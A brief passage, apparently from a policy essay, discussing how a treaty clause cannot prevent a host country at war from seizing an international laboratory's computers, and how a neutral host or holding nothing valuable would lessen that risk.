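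The treaty clause also cannot stop a host country that is at war from seizing the computers. A neutral host would reduce this danger. So would keeping nothing worth seizing in the building, but that again depends on what the laboratory chooses to study.
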